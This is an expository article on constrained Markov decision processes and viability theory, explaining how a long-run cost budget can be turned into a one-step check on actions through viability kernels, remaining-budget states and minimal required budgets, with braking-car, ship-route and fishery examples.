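# Viability theory in constrained Markov decision processes: how a long-run cost limit becomes a one-step check on actions

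## Markov decision processes with a cost budget

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models an agent that makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty and must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its costs within a budget. Engineers apply CMDPs to robots, ships, power systems and wireless networks. The budget usually covers the whole future, so it is hard to tell at any single step whether the next action is allowed. Viability theory, which studies systems that must stay within limits forever, suggests a way to decide this with a check at each step.

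### States, actions and values

The plain Markov decision process (MDP), which has no budget, came out of operations research in the 1950s. A ship can illustrate its parts. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) work with traffic in the Singapore Strait, a narrow, crowded waterway where vessels must keep clear of one another, restricted zones and land.

- State s: everything about the present that bears on what happens next. For the ship, this means its own position, speed and heading and those of the vessels nearby.
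- Action a: what the agent can choose in a state, such as slowing down or turning ten degrees to port.
- Transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a): the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. In a cross-current, a turn might produce the intended heading nine times in ten and a drift out of the lane once in ten.
- Reward r(s, a): a number the agent earns at each step, say 1 for every mile of progress.
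- Policy π: a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. "Slow down whenever another vessel is within a mile" is part of one.
- Discount factor γ: a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward arriving t steps from now by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, however the agent got there.

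The value function gives the expected discounted reward from a state s under a policy π:

U(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], with s₀ = s.

Here E is the average over the random ways a run can unfold, and the sum is over t = 0, 1, 2, and so on forever. A policy that earns 1 at every step has value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 when γ = 0.9.

The best achievable value, U*, satisfies the Bellman equation:

U*(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) U*(s′) },

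where the sum now runs over the possible next states s′. Suppose a ship at anchor can stay, which earns 1, or sail, which earns nothing now and leads to a state worth 12. Sailing is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Staying one more step and then sailing is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10.8 = 10.72, so the ship should sail at once.

Once U* is known, the equation lets the agent solve a long-run problem by comparing the actions available now. It rests on the principle that a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it reaches. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, describe this principle as close to an axiom of the field.

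### Adding the budget

A CMDP adds a cost c(s, a), which is zero or positive, and a budget B. The literature usually credits the model to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. In its most common form the problem is to choose the policy π that

maximises R(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ B.

If the cost of each step is at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the total discounted cost is at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so only a budget below 100 restricts the choice of policy.

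An MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that picks one definite action in each state. The best policy of a CMDP is in general random, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. For example, a ship chooses once between a short route, with reward 1 and cost 10, and a long route, with reward 0 and cost 0, under a budget of 5 on expected cost. Always taking the short route exceeds the budget, so the only fixed choice allowed is the long route, which gives no reward. The optimal policy is to choose by tossing a fair coin, which gives an expected reward of 0.5 and an expected cost of exactly 5.

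### Three kinds of limit

That ship respects its budget on average and overspends by a factor of two on half its voyages. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the limit was for. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, catalogue seven ways of writing a safety constraint. The distinctions that matter most for viability are these, where F is a set of forbidden states:

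| Limit | Condition | The coin-tossing ship, B = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter a forbidden state | P(sₜ ∈ F for some t) = 0 | Fails if the cost of 10 comes from entering F |
| Every-run limit | P(Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ B) = 1 | Fails: half the runs cost 10 |
| Average limit | E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ B | Holds exactly |

A policy that meets the every-run limit also meets the average limit, but a policy can meet the average limit without meeting the every-run limit, as in the ship example. All three limits coincide when the cost is 1 in a forbidden state and 0 elsewhere, and B = 0. Costs cannot be negative, so an average of zero rules out even one run with a positive cost. The stricter limits can reduce the reward. Under an every-run limit of 5, the ship must always take the long route and earns 0 instead of 0.5.

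A limit on probability falls between a limit that must always hold and one that must hold on average. It might require, for example, that at least 95% of runs never enter a forbidden state. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a different requirement from an average limit, although a suitable choice of cost makes the average limit strong enough to imply it. If the cost counts visits to forbidden states without discounting, its average is the expected number of visits, which is never less than the probability of at least one visit. An average of at most 0.05 visits per run therefore guarantees that at least 95% of runs avoid forbidden states. The probability limit does not imply the average limit. A ship that enters a forbidden zone on 5% of voyages and stays there for 100 steps each time meets the 95% requirement but averages 5 visits per voyage, 100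 times the 0.05 limit.

In practice too, some runs can cost far more than the average. *Saute RL* (2022) compares safe-learning methods on a simulated car task, including TRPO-Lagrangian, which controls average cost. During training, TRPO-Lagrangian's mean cost per run was 16.65, but one run in ten cost about 51 or more and one in a hundred about 64 or more. The same problem arises for AI agents with an allowance for each request. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) notes that a limit on expected cost does not directly express whether any one request stayed within its allowance.

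### Why a limit on the whole future is awkward

Whether an action is acceptable depends on the costs that follow it, not just on the action itself. If B = 5 and an action costs 3 now, it is acceptable if and only if the policy's later discounted costs total at most 2.

A controller that checks the constraint only a few steps ahead can also reach a state where a violation is unavoidable. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that must brake for an obstacle under a controller that plans five steps ahead. The controller checks the constraint only within those five steps, so at first the car keeps driving. By the fourth step it is braking as hard as it can, but a violation is already unavoidable, even though every state it has passed through satisfied the constraint. Constraining infinitely many steps would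 prevent this, but they observe that the resulting problem is difficult to solve directly.

Limits on long-run averages create a stranger difficulty, which Haviv (1996) discovered in *On constrained Markov decision processes*. Chong and colleagues work through the example, in which the system has a one-half probability of entering a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever the agent does. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the agent makes its only choice. Action a pays $10 a step. Action b pays $20 a step, but the system then spends 10% of its time in bad states. The limit on the expected share of time in bad states is 12.5%.

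An agent that begins at the start must take a at y, because taking b would give an average of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, which exceeds the limit. An agent that begins at y may take b, because 10% is under the limit. The same action in the same state is therefore forbidden in one case and allowed in the other, because the first average includes a branch that can no longer happen once the agent reaches y. The example uses long-run frequencies instead of discounted cost, but expected discounted cost averages over branches in the same way.

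So the optimal policy from the start is not optimal from y, and Bellman's principle fails in its ordinary form. Haviv found that limits on each individual run do not have this defect. Chong and colleagues recover a version of the principle for averages by changing the constraint along the way. The unlucky branch has used 7.5 percentage points, which leaves a limit of 5% at y, and a is the right choice under that limit. They concede that Haviv might well have been unsatisfied, since the limit at y still depends on what might have happened elsewhere.

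In the usual formulation, whether a policy is feasible may depend on where it starts, and Chang (2023), in *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality*, writes that no one has established a Bellman-type equation for this formulation. If the model is known and not too large, linear programming is a way around this. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Altman showed that the problem becomes a linear program if one solves for the discounted fraction of time that the agent spends in each state-action pair. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of those fractions. However, the program solves for all states together, and the resulting policy fits one starting distribution and one budget.

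### Putting a price on cost

When the agent has to learn, the common approach is the Lagrangian method, which charges for cost instead of forbidding it. In the form that *SHAPO* (2026) gives, the agent maximises

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − B),

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. For any fixed λ this is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, and the Bellman equation works again. The remaining task is to find the price. The documentation of a widely used software library, OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, gives the standard rule: after each round of training, replace λ by

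max(0, λ + η (C(π) − B)),

with η a small step size. The price goes up while the policy overspends and down while it underspends.

*Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) develops the theory behind this approach for a class of problems that includes discounted cost. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that there is no duality gap if at least one policy stays strictly under the budget (Slater's condition). This means that at the best Lagrange multiplier, the maximum of L equals the best reward available within the budget. The dominant method in practice is PPO-Lagrangian, which applies the multiplier within PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

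Equal values do not guarantee a usable policy, however. With multiplier λ, the ship's short route is worth 1 − 10λ and the long route 0. The ship always takes the short route when λ is below 0.1 and the long route when λ is above 0.1. At exactly 0.1, all policies are equally good, including ones that break the budget. No value of λ therefore makes the fair coin the only best policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which no weighted sum of rewards produces the optimal policy.

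Training on this problem alternates between the two routes. The ship takes the short route, exceeds the budget by 5, and the price rises above 0.1. It then switches to the long route, comes in 5 under budget, and the price falls again. Over many rounds the average cost is close to 5, which is roughly what the usual guarantee covers. Lu and colleagues explain that this guarantee typically applies to a mixture policy, which stores every policy from training and draws one at random for use. Each stored policy may violate the limit by a wide margin, and in the ship's case each one costs either 10 or nothing.

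They also prove a guarantee for the single final policy. To bring its error below ε, their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε^3.5 policy updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about eleven times as many updates. This improves on the mixture result, but it still concerns average cost and does not cover the policies the agent uses during training.

If the agent learns in the real world, the harm occurs while it is following those policies. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to oscillation and overshoot in λ. The standard rule reacts only to the accumulated constraint violation, so they added terms for the violation's present size and rate of change, which makes the update a PID controller. Their experiments showed clear gains on a standard benchmark, but the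 comparison in *Saute RL* found no significant difference between this version and the ordinary one, even after considerable tuning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognised difficulty even with a single multiplier, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller to damp it. Users also have to choose the initial value of λ and the step size by hand. OmniSafe's documentation warns that large values may reduce the agent's reward and small ones may let it break the constraint.

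The Lagrange multiplier is hard to tune because the right value depends on the policy's cost, while the policy itself depends on the multiplier. Both also depend on the reward. Brahmanage and Kumar identify this coupling as the source of unstable learning. It also means that changing only the reward can make a safe agent unsafe, even if the dangers in its environment stay the same.

How much a bad policy matters during training depends on how the agent learns. In online learning, the agent acts in its environment and improves from the results, so its early mistakes have real consequences unless it trains in a simulator. In offline learning, it learns from a fixed set of recorded data and takes no actions until training is over. Offline learning suits the Singapore Strait, where collisions during training are unacceptable and years of traffic records exist. The risk comes after training, when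 the policy is used in situations that the records cover poorly. Of the online algorithms for average limits that Wachi and colleagues tabulate, only one guarantees safety during training. Several others guarantee it after convergence, and most guarantee it at neither stage.

When reward is the only concern, an agent can use the Bellman equation to act well for ever by comparing its options one step at a time. Viability theory aims to provide a similar one-step test for safety. Its central object is the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one policy can respect the constraint for ever. For cost budgets, Haviv's example suggests that the state will have to include some record of the remaining budget. The question is then whether a test on the current state and action alone can replace the constraint on the whole future.

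## The viability kernel and the one-step condition

A test on the current state and action can replace a constraint on the whole future if every action has a predictable result and the only constraint is a set of states that the agent must never enter. A CMDP expresses this constraint with a budget of zero and a cost of 1 in each forbidden state. In this case, a limit on the average cost is equivalent to a limit on the cost of every run. The test relies on the viability kernel, a set that mathematicians studied for differential equations long before machine learning researchers used it.

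### Nagumo, Aubin and the tangent condition

A leaf drifting on a pond can stay afloat for ever if, at every point of the bank, the current flows along the bank or back towards the middle. The current away from the bank doesn't matter. In 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved a theorem of this kind for differential equations x′ = f(x), where f(x) is the velocity of a system at the point x.

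The theorem needs an idea of direction that works for sets with edges and corners. Nagumo's was equivalent to one that Georges Bouligand had introduced about ten years earlier. For a set D and a point x in it, the contingent cone T_D(x) contains every velocity v for which

lim inf dist(x + hv, D) / h = 0 as h shrinks to 0.

A velocity v lies in T_D(x) if there are arbitrarily short times h for which moving from x at velocity v for time h misses D by a distance negligible compared with h. Inside D, every velocity qualifies. On the edge of a disc, half of all directions qualify, and at the corner of a square, a quarter do. Suppose that f is continuous and D is closed and bounded. By Nagumo's theorem, every starting point in D has a solution that stays in D for ever if and only if f(x) lies in T_D(x) for every x in D.

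Mathematicians forgot Nagumo's theorem and had rediscovered it at least fourteen times by 1968, according to *Viability Theorems for Ordinary and Stochastic Differential Equations*, the opening chapter of a 1991 book by Jean-Pierre Aubin. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) extends the theorem by proving a strict version, which uses a narrower cone and covers systems whose velocity is subject to small errors.

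In Nagumo's system, the velocity at each point is fixed. From 1976 Aubin developed a theory for systems with several possible velocities, inspired by the biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. Chance corresponds to the range of possible velocities, and necessity to the constraints the system must satisfy to survive. In *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, Aubin and Cellina (1982) contrast this theory with optimal control, which assumes a decision-maker who knows the future perfectly and chooses the best path once, at the start. They argue that economies and species have no such planner and only need to stay alive. The same mathematics applies to an agent that chooses its actions. If Φ(x) is the set of velocities the agent's actions can produce at x, the system obeys the differential inclusion x′ ∈ Φ(x).

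The central theorem for such systems appears in Aubin (1991), in *Viability Theorems for Differential Inclusions*, the third chapter of the same book. It has four conditions:

- D is a closed set in a space with finitely many dimensions.
- Each Φ(x) is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex. Convexity means that any mixture of two available velocities is also available.
- Φ is upper semicontinuous: states close to x offer no velocities far from those in Φ(x).
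- Speed grows at most linearly, so that |v| ≤ c(|x| + 1) for some constant c. This keeps the system from running off to infinity in a finite time.

Under these conditions, every starting point in D has a path that stays in D for ever if and only if Φ(x) and T_D(x) share at least one velocity at every x in D. So at each boundary point, at least one allowed velocity must not point out of D. Other allowed velocities may point outwards, so whether the system stays in D depends on which velocities are chosen. Aubin calls a set invariant if no path can leave it.

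The convexity condition is easy to overlook. In Aubin's example, a point on the line between −1 and 1 must move left at speed 1 when it is right of 0, and right at speed 1 when it is left of 0. At 0 it may do either. All the other conditions hold, including the tangent condition, yet no solution starts from 0. The point must turn back as soon as it moves in either direction, so it would have to stand still, but a velocity of 0 is not available. A solution exists if every velocity between −1 and 1 is made available at 0.

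Aubin proves the theorem by building a path out of short straight steps. The tangent condition ensures that a small correction is enough to make each step end in D, where the condition holds again and another step is possible. As the steps get shorter, the paths converge to a solution. The proof needs convexity and continuity only for this limit. In discrete time the system already moves in steps, so there is no limit to take and the argument is much simpler.

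### Safe states and viable actions in discrete time

Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2018) point out in *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* that continuous-time results rest mostly on conditions at the boundary, and that this approach does not work in discrete time. A system that moves in jumps can leave a set from a point deep inside it, so the condition has to hold at every state.

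For example, suppose a car is approaching a wall at speed v, with d free cells in front of it. Distances and speeds are whole numbers, and the car cannot reverse. At each step the driver raises the speed by 1, keeps it or lowers it by 1, and the car then moves v′ cells, where v′ is the new speed. The state changes from (d, v) to (d − v′, v′). States with d < 0 are forbidden because the car has driven into the wall.

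In general, let f(s, a) now stand for the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and let F be the set of forbidden states. The theory uses four definitions:

- Safe set G: all states outside F. For the car these are the states with d ≥ 0, at any speed.
- Viability kernel K: the states s₀ from which some endless sequence of actions keeps s₀, s₁, s₂, … all in G.
- Controlled invariant set D: a set of safe states in each of which some action leads to a state in D. The states in which the car stands still form one, because the driver can keep the speed at 0.
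- Viable action: in a state s of K, an action a for which f(s, a) is also in K.

Names vary between fields. A controlled invariant set is Aubin's viability domain, and Yang and colleagues call the kernel the maximum endlessly feasible region.

### Why one step is enough

Every controlled invariant set D lies inside the kernel K. From any state in D, some action leads to a state in D, and this can be repeated forever. All these states are safe, so the starting state belongs to K.

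The kernel K is also a controlled invariant set. For any state s₀ in K, there is by definition an endless safe run s₀, s₁, s₂, …. The rest of the run, s₁, s₂, s₃, …, is an endless safe run from s₁, so s₁ is in K too. The action that led from s₀ to s₁ is therefore viable, so every state in K has at least one viable action.

So K contains all the controlled invariant sets and is one of them, which makes it both their union and the largest of them.

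Deleting the first state reduces the infinite-horizon condition to a one-step condition because an infinite run is still infinite without its first state. A finite run gets shorter, so a safe five-step plan from s₀ guarantees only four safe steps from s₁. This is why planning five steps ahead was not enough for the braking controller.

The main result follows: a policy is safe from every state in the kernel if and only if it takes only viable actions there.

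If the policy starts in K and takes only viable actions, each next state is also in K. By induction the run never leaves K, and all states in K are safe. Now suppose the policy takes a non-viable action in some state s of K. The next state is outside K, where no endless safe run exists, so the policy enters F after finitely many steps, whatever it does afterwards. It is therefore not safe from s.

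Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, express the same result in terms of state-action pairs (s, a). They call the set of pairs that lead into K the viable set, and choosing only from this set is necessary and sufficient for safety. If a policy picks its actions at random, every action it might pick has to be viable. If transitions are random, every possible next state has to lie in K.

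A run may reach a forbidden state long after the action that took it out of the kernel. Once it has left, no later action can prevent the violation, but the run may pass through many safe states first. In a system with finitely many states, it can visit each of these safe states at most once. If it could return to one, the agent could repeat the loop forever, and that state would be in the kernel.

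The kernel can also be empty. Every policy then eventually violates the constraint from every state, and the only remedy is to change the constraint or the system.

### The kernel of the braking car

The most cautious driver brakes at every step. From speed v the car then moves v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on down to 1, a total of v(v − 1)/2 cells. No other driver can stop in less space, because the speed never falls by more than 1 per step. The kernel is therefore

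d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

We can confirm this from the definition of a controlled invariant set. If the inequality holds and the driver brakes, the new distance d − (v − 1) is at least (v − 1)(v − 2)/2, which is the same inequality at speed v − 1. At speed 0 the car stays where it is.

A new speed v′ is viable if the next state satisfies the inequality, that is, if d − v′ ≥ v′(v′ − 1)/2. Moving v′ to the other side gives the one-step test:

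d ≥ v′(v′ + 1)/2.

With 5 free cells and a speed of 4, the car is safe now but can't avoid hitting the wall, since it needs 6 cells to stop. Under full braking it goes from (5, 4) to (2, 3) and then to (0, 2), both safe, and hits the wall at the third step. With one more free cell, at (6, 4), braking to speed 3 requires 6 cells and passes the test. Keeping speed 4 would require 10 cells and accelerating to 5 would require 15, so both fail. If the driver keeps braking, the car goes through (3, 3), (1, 2) and (0, 1) and stops right against the wall.

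At speed 4 the test gives these results:

| Free cells d | Brake to 3 | Keep 4 | Accelerate to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Not viable | Not viable | Not viable |
| 6 to 9 | Viable | Not viable | Not viable |
| 10 to 14 | Viable | Viable | Not viable |
| 15 or more | Viable | Viable | Viable |

The driver does not have to plan the whole stop before each move, because the formula for the kernel already accounts for it. Finding the formula is the hard part. For the car it takes a line of arithmetic, but in most systems the kernel has to be computed iteratively or estimated from data.

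Ocaña Anaya and colleagues found another explicit kernel, for a fishery with two species, and applied the result to hake and anchovy off Peru. Every year, each stock must stay at or above its minimum, and the fishers must land a minimum catch of each species. Suppose heavier fishing always reduces next year's stock, and stocks exactly at their minimum would not shrink under the minimum catches. The kernel then consists of the states in which both stocks are at or above their minimum now and would still be there next year after the minimum catches. Looking one year ahead is enough because the manager can fish both stocks down to exactly their minimum and take a sustainable catch from then on.

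The fishery also shows why checking the boundary is not enough. Stocks at their minimum may be able to recover, while a state with plentiful stocks of both species is not viable because the predators would eat the prey below its minimum within a year.

### Why a test of the current state is not enough

The obvious test is whether the current state is safe. The car at (5, 4) passes it and still crashes.

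Testing whether the current state is in the kernel is better, but it doesn't show which action to take, and it detects a mistake only when it is too late to correct it. The car at (6, 4) passes whether the driver brakes or not. If the driver keeps the speed at 4, the car moves to (2, 4), where it first fails the test because it needs 6 cells to stop and has only 2.

A one-step test must check that the next state is in the viability kernel, not just in the safe set. Keeping speed 4 at (6, 4) leads to (2, 4), which is a safe state, so the action would pass a test that used the safe set. But at the next step, even full braking puts the car into the wall.

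That set can be any controlled invariant set D, not only the kernel, as long as the agent starts inside D. The proof is the same induction as before. For example, a cautious driver might require d ≥ v(v + 1)/2, which leaves v more cells than necessary. Braking preserves this inequality too, so the driver stays safe forever but has to start braking earlier.

However, a subset of the kernel is safe to use only if it is still controlled invariant. Suppose someone removes (3, 3) from the kernel as a precaution. At (6, 4), the only viable action is to brake, which leads to (3, 3). The driver now has no permitted action at (6, 4), even though every remaining state is viable.

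Mistakes in the other direction are sometimes harmless. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe consider a controller that has a preferred action in each state and takes the permitted action closest to it. They prove that the test only has to admit the action the controller would choose under the exact kernel and reject the non-viable actions that are at least as close to the preferred action. For example, a car at (15, 5) can keep its speed but cannot safely accelerate. If the driver always prefers to keep a steady speed, a test that wrongly permits acceleration there has no effect. The same error would let a driver who prefers to speed up accelerate unsafely, so the accuracy the test needs depends on the controller's preferences.

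### The kernel and the feasible set of one policy

The kernel depends on what the agent could do, not on what a particular policy achieves. The feasible set of a policy contains the states from which that policy respects the constraint forever. Yang and colleagues prove that this set is always part of the kernel, and that the kernel contains exactly the states that at least one policy can keep safe.

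The kernel and a particular driver's feasible set can differ greatly. For example, a driver might keep the speed constant while there are 6 or more free cells and brake when there are 5 or fewer. This works at speeds up to 3, because the car always begins to brake with at least 3 cells left, which is enough to stop. At speed 4 the driver always hits the wall, because the car begins to brake with at most 5 cells left and needs 6. The state (1000, 4) is therefore outside this driver's feasible set, although it is in the kernel with almost a thousand cells to spare.

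A policy can have a large feasible set without being useful. For example, the feasible set of a policy that always brakes is the whole kernel, but the car soon stops and stays there.

The difference affects what one can learn from trying out a policy. If the car stops in front of the wall, its starting state is in the kernel, since the car can stand still forever. If it crashes, the policy may be at fault, and the starting state is outside the kernel only if no other policy could have avoided the crash.

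Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, similarly distinguish the safe set, which depends only on the present state, from the feasible set, which depends on the policy. They require the policy to keep the state in the safe set with probability one, so their definition also covers policies that choose actions at random.

Yang and colleagues use a more realistic car to show how the feasible set changes during training. The car can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared and makes a decision every tenth of a second. Its kernel is approximately d ≥ v²/20, so at 20 metres per second it needs 20 metres to stop. They trained a policy under a constraint covering the next ten steps. After 10 training iterations, the policy's feasible set was small, and the car crashed from high-speed states. After 10,000 iterations, the set was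 close to that of the best controller under the same constraint. The kernel stayed the same because neither the car nor the obstacle had changed.

Their theory also distinguishes two properties that a state can have under the constraint a designer gives a controller. A state is initially feasible if some policy can now satisfy the constraint from that state. It is endlessly feasible if, in addition, every choice that the constraint permits leads to states where the constraint can still be satisfied, however long the agent continues. The definition covers every permitted choice because the agent chooses among them by reward, which has nothing to do with safety.

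With a short planning horizon, a state can be initially feasible without being endlessly feasible. If the driver at (5, 4) only has to stay clear of the wall for the next two steps, the state is initially feasible, because braking leads to (2, 3) and then (0, 2). It is not endlessly feasible, because the car hits the wall on the third step. Such weak constraints therefore accept some states outside the kernel. They also let the agent drive so aggressively that it crashes from some states inside the kernel.

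A constraint can also be too strict. In one of their experiments, Yang and colleagues required d ≥ v²/2, ten times the necessary distance. The car never crashed from the states that the constraint allowed, but the constraint excluded most of the states from which the car could have stopped.

Yang and colleagues prove that if a constraint requires the current state to be safe and the next one to lie in the kernel, every initially feasible state is also endlessly feasible. These states make up the whole kernel, so this one-step condition allows every state from which the agent can stay safe and no others.

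### Earning reward inside the kernel

Since viability depends only on the current state and action, the constraint amounts to a shorter list of actions in each state. The agent can ignore all states outside K and, in each state of K, choose the best of the viable actions. This is an ordinary MDP, and the Bellman equation holds again:

U*(s) = max { r(s, a) + γ U*(f(s, a)) }, over the viable actions a in s.

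Suppose the car earns 1 for every cell it moves, with γ = 0.9, and is at (10, 4). Accelerating to 5 is not viable, although it would earn the most immediately. If the driver keeps the speed at 4, the car moves to (6, 4). There it must brake at every step to stay safe, which earns 3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 5.61. Keeping the speed is worth 4 + 0.9 × 5.61 = 9.05, while braking at once is worth at most 8.71, so the driver should keep the speed at 4 for one step and then brake.

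An action that is viable in a state is viable however the agent reached that state, so a policy that is optimal from the start remains optimal from every state it visits. The dependence on the starting point that Haviv found therefore does not arise here.

Penalizing violations also works better here than it did for the ship with an average budget, where no multiplier made the right policy the only optimal one. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that for deterministic systems, under mild conditions, some finite penalty for entering a forbidden state makes the optimal policies of the unconstrained problem both safe and optimal for the constrained one. Any larger penalty also works. The smallest such penalty depends on the rewards, the dynamics and the discount factor, and is often impossible to calculate. It has to be larger with heavy discounting, because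 a crash several steps away then counts for little at the moment when the driver could still prevent it.

All of this assumes that no violation is allowed. An agent with a positive budget may be able to enter a costly state and still respect the limit, but that depends on how much cost it has already accumulated, which cannot be determined from the car's distance and speed.

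## Adding the remaining budget to the state when the limit binds every run

Adding the remaining budget to the state turns a limit on accumulated cost into a limit on states, so the argument for the one-step condition applies again. This works directly when every run must stay within the budget. If the limit applies to the average instead, the budget must be updated differently.

### Tracking what is left

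Let b be the remaining budget, which starts at B. When the agent pays a cost c, the remaining budget becomes

b′ = (b − c) / γ.

The remaining budget is divided by γ because costs one step later are discounted by γ, so the same budget covers 1/γ times as much cost. With γ = 0.9, an agent that has a budget of 5 and incurs a cost of 0.5 has 4.5 left, which becomes 4.5/0.9 = 5 when discounting restarts at the next step.

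The state is now the pair (s, b), and the forbidden states are those with b < 0. Avoiding them for ever is the same as respecting the budget. To prove this, multiply the update by γᵗ⁺¹ and rearrange it, so that it gives the discounted cost of step t:

γᵗcₜ = γᵗbₜ − γᵗ⁺¹bₜ₊₁.

In the sum over the first n steps, each term on the right cancels with its neighbour, and only the first and the last remain:

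c₀ + γc₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹cₙ₋₁ = B − γⁿbₙ.

If b never falls below zero, the right-hand side never exceeds B, so the discounted cost so far is at most B at every step, and so is the total over the whole run. Conversely, suppose the total is at most B and no cost is negative. Then the discounted cost of the first n steps cannot exceed the total, so it is also at most B, and bₙ cannot be negative.

The second half of the proof fails if some costs are negative, because a later refund can make up for early overspending. For example, with γ = 1/2 and a budget of 2, a run might cost 3 at the first step, refund 4 at the second and cost nothing afterwards. Its discounted total is 3 − 4/2 = 1, which is within the budget, but the remaining budget goes from 2 to −2 and then to 4. The rule b ≥ 0 would forbid this run, though it still never admits a run that overspends in total.

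A lower floor fixes this. If no refund exceeds M, all future refunds together are worth at most M/(1 − γ), so the correct condition is that b never falls below −M/(1 − γ). *A Convergent Approximation of the Pareto Optimal Set* (Guigue, 2012) uses the same idea for continuous time with a deadline and no discounting. There the floor at each moment is the negative of the most the agent could still recover before the deadline, so it rises to zero as the deadline approaches.

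### The kernel lies above the least future cost

Suppose again that every action has a predictable result and that costs are not negative. The least future cost V*(s) is then the smallest discounted total that any sequence of actions can achieve from s, and Q*(s, a) is the smallest total after first taking a. A remaining budget b is enough in state s if and only if b ≥ V*(s). The viability kernel of the enlarged system is therefore

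K = { (s, b) : b ≥ V*(s) }.

On a graph with the states along the bottom and the budget up the side, this is the region on and above the curve V*. Guigue proves the corresponding result for continuous time.

The one-step check follows from a line of algebra. An action is viable if the next pair (s′, b′) lies in the kernel, which means V*(s′) ≤ (b − c(s, a))/γ. Multiplying by γ and moving the cost to the other side gives

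Q*(s, a) = c(s, a) + γV*(s′) ≤ b.

Brahmanage and Kumar prove that in a deterministic system a policy respects the budget if and only if every action it takes passes this test. V* and Q* don't depend on the reward or the initial budget, so the agent can compute them once and reuse them for any task and budget in the same environment.

The difference between having money left and having enough shows up in the simplest possible system, where the agent pays 1 at every step whatever it does. With γ = 1/2, the least future cost is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. The remaining budget develops as follows:

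| Initial budget | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

An agent that starts with a budget of 1.5 could never have respected the limit, even though it is not yet overdrawn after two steps. In this example the gap between b and V* doubles at every step, so an initial budget of 1.999 is also too small, although it takes eleven steps to fall below zero. In general, the gap grows by a factor of 1/γ when the agent takes the lowest-cost action and by less, or not at all, when it takes a costlier one.

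Surplus budget can grow without limit, but the agent does not need to track the budget above c_max/(1 − γ), where c_max is an upper bound on the cost of each step. A budget of that size covers any possible future, so all larger budgets are equivalent to it. Capping the budget there keeps the new part of the state within a fixed range.

With more than one kind of cost, the agent needs a budget for each, and the kernel becomes harder to describe. Brahmanage and Kumar extend their method by testing each cost separately and keeping only the states and actions that pass every test. This can admit states from which no policy meets all the limits. Suppose an agent has a budget of 0.5 each for fuel and noise, and must choose once between an action that costs 1 in fuel only and an action that costs 1 in noise only. The least future cost is zero for both fuel and noise, so the state passes both tests,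 but either action breaks a limit. The two minima come from different policies, and the agent can follow only one. Guigue's version of the kernel avoids this problem by storing, for each state, all the combinations of costs that no other policy improves on in every respect. A state is viable if its budgets cover at least one of those combinations.

### The minimal required budget when moves are random

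When an action can have several results, a limit that binds every run must hold for each of them. Let the minimal required budget m(s, a) be the smallest remaining budget b with which the agent can take action a in state s and be certain of respecting the limit afterwards.

Suppose the agent takes a, pays c(s, a) and finds itself in s′. It now has (b − c(s, a))/γ left, and it needs at least the smallest m available in s′. So b must be at least c(s, a) + γ minₐ′ m(s′, a′). The agent does not know in advance which s′ will occur, so b has to be large enough for the most expensive one:

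m(s, a) = max { c(s, a) + γ minₐ′ m(s′, a′) }, over every s′ with P(s′ | s, a) > 0.

An action a passes the one-step check in state s if m(s, a) ≤ b, where b is the remaining budget. The new budget then covers at least one action in whichever state s′ follows. By induction, the agent always has a permitted action and b never falls below zero, so by the telescoping sum the run stays within B. If the action fails the check, at least one possible successor leaves the agent with too little budget, and no later policy can then rule out overspending.

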